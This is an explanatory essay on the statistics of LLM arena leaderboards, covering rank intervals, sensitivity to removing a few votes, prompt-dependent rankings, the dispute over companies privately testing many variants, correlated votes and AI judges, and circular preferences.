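In the late-November table, Carbon leads Muse Wonder by 15 points, but their intervals overlap by a point because the margins of 10 and 6 add up to 16. A direct test of the gap is less strict, because the two errors are unlikely to be large in opposite directions at once. The 95% margin for the gap is √(10² + 6²), or 11.7 points, so Carbon's lead would be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.01.

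When two models have equal margins of error, their intervals don't overlap only if the gap between their scores exceeds 2.77 standard errors of the difference, compared with 1.96 for a direct test of the difference. Two equally strong models would have non-overlapping intervals about once in 180 comparisons, whereas the direct test would wrongly find a difference about once in 20.

However, the more models a leaderboard compares, the more likely this stricter rule is to produce a false difference. Suppose a group of models are equally strong and their scores have equal, independent margins of error. The chance that at least one pair of intervals doesn't overlap is below 5% with up to five models, 15% with ten and 38% with 20.

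The individual intervals have the same limitation. If each of 427 intervals has a 95% chance of containing the model's true score, about 21 will miss it on average. Arena's current margins are too narrow to include the widening that LMSYS used in 2024. A Bonferroni correction for 427 models would multiply each standard error by about 3.9 instead of 1.96, widening Carbon's margin from 10 points to about 20.

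### Recomputing the intervals for 45 models

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared Arena's rank spreads with intervals designed to contain each model's true rank at least 95% of the time. The comparison used a public set of 140,000 arena votes and included only the 45 models with more than 2,000 matches each.

The method tests each model against the other 44, using the estimated error of the gap between each pair. It runs one set of tests to find significantly better models and another to find significantly worse ones. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of significantly better models, and its worst possible rank is 45 minus the number of significantly worse ones.

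Both sets of tests use Holm's procedure, which corrects for the number of comparisons. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the first to be below 2.5% divided by 44, the second below 2.5% divided by 43, and so on. It stops at the first comparison that fails. The required gap therefore starts at about 3.25 standard errors and can fall to 1.96 by the last comparison.

The new intervals were identical to Arena's for 23 of the 45 models, wider for 21 and narrower for one. Close agreement is expected because Arena's rule, when two models have equal margins, requires a gap of 2.77 standard errors, which is between Holm's strictest and most lenient thresholds. Most of the wider intervals grew by one or two places. Claude Sonnet 4's interval changed the most, from 27–32 to 25–35. Both methods gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led by 44 points, an interval containing only first place.

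The new method narrowed the rank interval of only one model, Magistral Medium, a Mistral model in last place. Its range was 43 to 45 under Arena's rule and 44 to 45 under the new method. The model in 43rd place was 19.6 points ahead. Their score intervals overlapped because this gap was smaller than the sum of their margins, 22.2 points. But the gap was larger than its own margin of 15.8 points, and by then Holm's threshold had become lenient enough for the difference to count.

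The 95% guarantee applies to each model separately, not to all 45 ranks at once. Neuhof and Benjamini note that this guarantee isn't enough when someone chooses a model after seeing the ranking. Someone who looks up only the leader's interval has picked the model most likely to have been lucky, so the interval may miss the model's true rank more than 5% of the time.

The bootstrap, which resamples the data, is not a reliable substitute when models are equally strong. If three models tie for first place, each one's true rank is the whole range from first to third, and an interval must contain that whole range. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with such ties, bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for their method.

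They also calculated a second kind of interval, which predicts a model's rank on a new task. More data on the existing tasks makes each measured rank more precise, but a model's ability still varies from task to task. On a benchmark of 57 school and professional subjects, 15 models fell into clear groups in high school macroeconomics but were almost impossible to separate in abstract algebra.

Arena's separate leaderboards also differ by more than chance. In late November, Carbon was first for general chat but fourth for web development, 53 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which was eighth for chat. Collecting more chat votes would not make the chat ranking a better guide to web development.

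### Ranks in the first weeks

New models enter the leaderboard with a few thousand votes, so their first ranks are especially uncertain. On 3 August, IT之家 reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, which Arena had added the day before, had entered in fifth place with 1496 points. By early September it was 22nd with 1480 ± 6, and in late November it was 26th with 1484 ± 4. Its rank fell between September and November even though its score rose, because stronger models had joined.

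The table compares ten models' early scores with their scores in late November. The early scores come from IT之家's August and September tables, an Arena page of 18 November, and *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the leaders' debut scores.

| Model | Early score | Late November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1496 | 1484 | −12 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1518 | 1512 | −6 |
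| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1499 | 1493 | −6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1525 | 1520 | −5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1509 | 1507 | −2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1504 | 1502 | −2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1528 | 1527 | −1 |
| Muse Wonder | 1513 | 1512 | −1 |
| Kimi K3 | 1485 | 1488 | +3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1494 | 1498 | +4 |

Eight of the ten scores fell. Some decline is unsurprising, because models that start with a lucky score are more likely to reach the top and make the news. But the smallest changes mean little, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which already had more than 60,000 votes each in September, also lost one or two points by late November.

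Luck may not explain all of Qwen's 16-point decline. If Qwen entered with about 3,000 votes, as Fable 5.1 did, its first score had an error margin of about 11 points. The September score included those early votes, so chance alone would rarely move it more than about 9 points from the first score. Qwen's first voters, prompts or opponents may have differed from the later ones. When Arena updated the score of a new image model in May, it said that the new figure reflected its full user base and that scores stabilize as public use grows.

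### How news reports treat small gaps

In its headlines and commentary, IT之家 doesn't always follow its own rule that gaps inside the margin of error count as ties. When Carbon entered the leaderboard with a 4-point lead, IT之家 wrote in its headline that the model had powerfully taken the top spot, but described it in the article as tied for first with Argon.

Two weeks later, the site reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had risen most clearly among Chinese models. It had gained one point, with an error margin of 8, and moved from 29th to 27th. The week before, IT之家 had reported that the same model had lost three points and fallen five places.

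The site also announced Gemini 4 Neon as a new entry two weeks in a row, first labeled "High" and then "xHigh". The two entries had 5,555 and 5,611 votes and scores one point apart, so the second was probably the same model under a corrected label.

Some reports make the opposite mistake of treating real differences as ties. In July, IT之家 described the top five models as tied within statistical error because their scores were less than 30 points apart. But first place scored 1505 ± 8 and fifth scored 1494 ± 4, so the 11-point gap between them was larger than its 95% margin of 8.9 points. No single cutoff works for every pair, because the margin of a gap depends on how many votes both models have.

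杨 reported that Google took the top three places in the late-November ranking. Neon and Muse Wonder both had a rounded score of 1512, so third place depended on a difference of less than a point. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the chance that Neon was truly better than Muse Wonder was close to 50%.

Arena encourages such readings on its overview page. On 22 November, it introduced Carbon as "7 points above rank 2" without giving a margin of error, and it used the same format for Carbon's one-point lead in software and IT services.

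## What happens to arena rankings when votes, prompts or entries change

An arena's margin of error describes how much a score would vary if the same crowd voted again on the same mix of prompts. The order can also change for reasons this margin leaves out, such as an operator discarding a few votes, visitors starting to ask about different things, or a company testing 27 versions of a model and publishing only one.

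### Removing the most influential votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for a small set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every set is impossible because 57,477 votes contain 1.65 billion sets of two and more than 30 trillion sets of three.

The method starts with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes. For the two models on either side of a boundary, such as first and second place, it estimates how much the gap between them would change if any one vote counted slightly less. It then deletes the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead, which can include votes between other models, and fits the ratings again. The second fit is exact, so it confirms any change in the order. The method can miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would also change the order,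 so the true minimum may be lower than the numbers below.

| Data | Votes | Removed to change the top rating | Removed to change first place by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
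| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

On Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes moved OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. Both votes were losses to much weaker models, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting three votes was enough to swap the fifth and sixth models.

Upsets like these have the most influence because each result moves a model's fitted rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected result. A loss in a match that the model had a 95% chance of winning moves its rating almost twice as much as a loss to an equal. Even so, if a model has played 5,000 matches against equally strong opponents, deleting one such upset raises its rating by only about 0.13 points. The two leaders must therefore have had almost identical ratings.

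The last column ranks models by the arena's own 95% intervals. This rule gives the upper end of the rank spread, and several models can share first place. Huang and colleagues counted a change whenever a model joined or left the group in first place. On Chatbot Arena, deleting 29 votes let another model join. A change in this group is milder than a change of leader, which is probably why Search Arena needed fewer deletions under this rule than under the first.

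MT-bench's ranking was much harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully written questions and expert judges made the ranking more robust. But MT-bench covers only six models, so a wider gap between the top models could also explain the result. Rankings of professional basketball teams, which involve neither prompts nor voters, were nearly as sensitive as Chatbot Arena's. Deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

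### Why a worst-case removal differs from random error

A worst-case search removes only votes that favor the leader, while random error affects votes for both models. Suppose A has beaten B in 5,100 of 10,000 matches. A's lead of 200 wins is two standard errors, so it is just statistically significant. Deleting 201 of A's wins, or 2% of the matches, puts B ahead. Deleting 201 matches at random removes roughly as many wins from A as from B and typically changes the lead by about 14, so the order would almost never reverse.

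The fraction of matches that must be deleted to reverse a ranking shrinks as data accumulate, even when the evidence is equally strong. After a million matches, a lead of two standard errors is 2,000 wins, and deleting about 0.2% of the matches, all of them wins for the leader, reverses it. A ranking is therefore not necessarily unreliable just because deleting a tiny percentage of matches would change it.

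Huang and colleagues also ran 100 trials on each arena, deleting a random 1% of its votes each time. Chatbot Arena's top model stayed first in 77% of the trials, and in 97% when they deleted only 0.1%. In every other data set, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials.

Those two percentages imply that the leaders were nearly tied. Deleting 1% of votes at random typically shifts a gap by a tenth of its standard error. The lead survived 77% of such deletions, so it must have been about 0.07 standard errors, and the 97% figure implies about 0.06. With a lead that small, the first-place model has about a 53% chance of being truly better. An ordinary margin of error would have shown that first place was uncertain, just as deleting the two votes did.

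The search is still useful because it doesn't assume that votes are independent and it identifies the votes responsible. An operator can then check whether they came from one account or from a bot. Operators regularly discard suspicious votes, so where two votes decide first place, the exact filtering rule may decide it too. The 29-vote result matters more here, because one enthusiast could cast 29 votes in an afternoon. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which attackers could change the top of Chatbot Arena by adding a few hundred votes to 1.7 million.

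### Rankings that depend on the prompt

A different mix of prompts can reorder models even if the models and voters stay the same. For example, model A might win 60% of votes against model B on coding prompts but 45% on all others. If 20% of the prompts are about coding, A wins 48% of votes overall and ranks below B. If that share rises to 40%, A wins 51% and ranks above B.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) estimates how models' ranks vary with prompt category. It gives every model a basic rating plus an adjustment for each category a prompt belongs to. The paper fits these ratings to a public set of about 140,000 arena votes, leaving out ties, for ten models and ten categories. The table gives the estimated ranks of five of the models for prompts with a single category tag, with 95% rank intervals in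 brackets.

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–8) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 9 (6–10) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 7 (2–9) | 5 (2–9) | 4 (1–8) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 8 (1–10) |

The method gives each of ten models an interval of possible ranks in each of ten categories. Only two of these 100 intervals contain a single rank, and the average interval covers almost seven of the ten possible ranks. The intervals imply that the method could not settle 575 of 900 comparisons, or 64%, counting each pair twice, once from each model's side. The method separated the models best in code, where it left 43 of 90 comparisons unsettled. In problem solving it left 66 unsettled, and eight of the ten models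 could have ranked first.

Some changes in rank between categories are too large to dismiss as chance. Qwen-Max ranks in the top four for code but in the bottom five for specificity, meaning prompts with precise requirements. Avelar Menendez and colleagues placed Grok-4 last for complex coding prompts with six tags and first for creative prompts with four tags, and in both cases its interval included no other rank. An overall rating averages such results over whatever prompts visitors happened to send.

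They also studied five older models on prompts of different lengths. GPT-4-1106-preview was clearly first for prompts shorter than 240 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Beyond 1,127 tokens, each of the five could have held any rank. The ranks are this uncertain because the method assumes that ratings change in a straight line with length, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the ratings for long prompts. The models may still differ in how well they handle long prompts.

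### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and choose which to publish. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the months before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and ten that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models there.

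"The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that publishing only the best of several scores inflates a model's ranking. It reports a test of this in which one model, Aya-Vision-8B, was entered twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them.

Arena replied that scores of 1069 (±27) and 1054 (±18/22) agree within noise, and the arithmetic supports this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports margins of about 21 points for each copy of the model, which give the 17-point gap between them a 95% margin of 30 points. With margins of that size, two copies of one model would score at least 17 points apart 27% of the time, and about 12 points apart on average.

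This doesn't refute the criticism, because keeping the best of several scores takes advantage of chance differences between them. A company that entered both copies and kept the higher score would gain several places without improving its model. The experiment shows that this can happen, and the reply shows that chance alone can explain it.

In a second test, two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of 34, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant. Choosing that variant would be partly luck and partly sound product testing, the use that Arena defends.

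The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Arena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024, any provider may use it, and large laboratories enter more variants because they build more. Arena helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls the practice undisclosed and recommends publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time.

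### How much the best of several entries gains

The largest disagreement is over the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers chose that amount arbitrarily. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

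For variants of equal strength, no such choice is necessary. If a company enters ten, the highest score is less than z standard errors too high only when all ten are, which has probability Φ(z)^10. This reaches one half at z = 1.50, so the winner's typical error is about one and a half standard errors upward. The exact average for n variants is

average excess = ∫ z × n × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

where φ is the height of the bell curve at z. It gives 1.54 for ten variants and 2.00 for 27. The table converts these figures to rating points, using the standard error for evenly matched opponents without ties.

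| Equal variants | Excess in standard errors | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Arena's figure of 11 points is close to the 14 in the table, which ties would lower to about 13. With thousands of votes per variant, luck alone can't produce a 100-point gain, so most of a gain that large would have to come from real differences between the variants.

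When variants do differ in strength, choosing the top scorer rewards some real quality as well as luck. Suppose the true strengths of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each variant has 3,000 votes. The winner then scores about 18 points above the family's average, with 13 of those points due to real strength and five due to luck. Fresh votes from the same crowd would confirm the 13 points, though they are still a substantial advantage over a competitor that could test only one variant.

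Even the smaller figures matter at the top of a leaderboard. A gain of 13 points equals half the score range of the top ten models on Arena in late November 2026.

### When fresh votes remove the gain

A score based only on votes cast after the company has chosen its variant has no selection error, because luck in the earlier votes can affect which variant the company chooses but not how people vote afterward. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, likewise recommend confirming results with independent data to separate selection from evaluation.

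If the arena pools old and new votes, the error fades gradually:

remaining excess = original excess × old votes / all votes

After the dispute, Arena announced that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. If a company tests 27 equally good variants with 2,000 votes each, the top variant's score starts about 16 points too high. Adding 2,000 votes halves the excess to 8 points, with a 95% margin of about 11 points, and adding 29,000 instead reduces the excess to one point. A score based only on the 2,000 new votes would have no upward bias, but its margin would be wider, at 15 points.

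Retesting does not correct for luck if the company again publishes only the variant with the luckiest result, or if the model stops receiving votes soon after its release. It also does not remove bias, such as an advantage from appealing to the arena's particular voters.

Yang and Chen also calculated how large a lead has to be when the number of hidden variants is unknown. An ordinary one-sided test requires a lead of 1.645 standard errors. If 27 variants were each exactly as good as a rival, and their results against it were independent, at least one would pass this test 75% of the time. The threshold therefore has to rise to about 2.9 standard errors, or about 2.7 if the calculation accounts for all 27 facing the same rival.

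They applied this to a fit of 135,632 arena votes. Most neighboring models at the top were between 0.04 and 1.4 standard errors apart, too close to separate even if no company had privately tested extra variants. The first-place model led the second by 2.47 standard errors, which passes the ordinary test but not one that assumes the company tried 27 variants. Both models came from the same provider, and nobody outside the company knows how many variants it tried. One gap slightly further down the ranking, at 3.9 standard errors, passed both tests.

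### Votes that are not independent

Votes by one person, or on similar prompts, carry less information than the margins so far assume. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of matches = n / design effect

Here n is the number of matches, m is the number of matches in each group of related matches, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 votes give about as much information as 530 independent ones. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, and 1,000 votes give about as much information as 290 independent ones.

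When groups differ in size, m has to be an average over votes, not over people. Suppose 500 people cast one vote each and ten enthusiasts cast 50 each, with a correlation of 0.1. Averaged over votes, m is 25.5, so the design effect is 3.45 and the 1,000 votes carry as much information as about 290 independent ones. Averaging over people would give an m of about two and a design effect of only 1.1. One person's votes can never carry more information than 1/ρ independent votes, which is ten in this example.

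On Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, identical prompts have almost no effect on the estimated error. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) allowed votes on the same prompt to be correlated in any way and found that the median standard error stayed the same to three decimal places. That check doesn't account for correlation between votes on similar prompts or between several votes by one person.

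A broader check compares the variance in results for each pair of models with the variance expected if votes were independent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found 1.71 times the expected variance in arena votes up to August 2024 and 1.13 times in a smaller set from 2025. If correlated votes were the only cause, margins of error would have to be 31% wider for the first set and 6% wider for the second. Some of the excess probably comes from using one rating per model, which doesn't fit every pair exactly. That misfit is easier to detect with more votes per pair, so the lower figure for 2025 doesn't prove that votes have become more independent.

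AI judges share errors much more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same formula to nine judges from seven model families and found them worth about two independent votes. A correlation of roughly 0.44 between judges is enough to reduce nine votes to about two.

Judges can also vary in how well they notice differences in quality. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated judges of unequal sensitivity and fitted ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings to their votes. As comparisons accumulated, the 95% intervals contained the true values less often, because the intervals shrank around estimates that stayed biased. When they estimated each judge's sensitivity along with the ratings, the share of intervals containing the true value stayed near 95%.

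### When results run in a circle

Votes can produce a cycle in which each of three models beats one and loses to another, even if every voter is consistent. If a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. Three kinds of prompt could have the same effect. More votes make each result more certain, but a Bradley-Terry fit still gives all three models the same rating.

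*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested single AI judges on sets of three long answers to the same question. Their preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

Circles, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are easy to find in raw arena results but prove little. If three models are equally strong, their results will form a circle by chance one time in four, and a group of 20 models contains 1,140 sets of three where one could appear. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives an example from early Chatbot Arena data, among the small models RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy.

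*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tested whether arena votes contain more circularity (A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A) than chance would create. It started with the 57,477 votes that Huang and colleagues used and kept only decisive votes between pairs of models with at least 100 such votes, which left 32 models and 15,001 votes. Even the best-fitting ratings left 4.2% of the variation in win rates unexplained, measured on the log-odds scale. In 2,000 data sets simulated from win probabilities that ratings fit perfectly, chance left an average of 2.5% unexplained, and the share rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). The evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half-wins.

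The excess is real but small, equivalent to win probabilities that are wrong by about two percentage points. It can also arise when no models beat each other in a circle. For example, if A beats B in 60% of matches and B beats C in 60%, ratings predict that A beats C in 69%. If A actually beats C in 62%, this test counts the difference as circularity, although the order A, B, C is still correct. No single set of three models differed clearly from what chance would produce.

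Bakshi and colleagues found a likely source of much of the misfit between ratings and results in 1.8 million votes. When two closely related models are compared directly, the stronger one wins more often than their ratings imply. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%, which is a lead of 105 rating points instead of 73. Across all pairs, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted between two versions of one model, and 1.26 times as large between two sizes of the same generation. Such models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters judge them on the few details that differ.

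Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard's order, and statistical models that allow for circles predicted new votes almost no better than ordinary ratings did. The correction matters more to someone deciding whether to switch to a model's next version. A few hundred direct votes between the two can be a better guide than the gap between their ratings. For example, their ratings implied a 55% chance that Yi-Large-Preview would beat Yi-Large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive matches.
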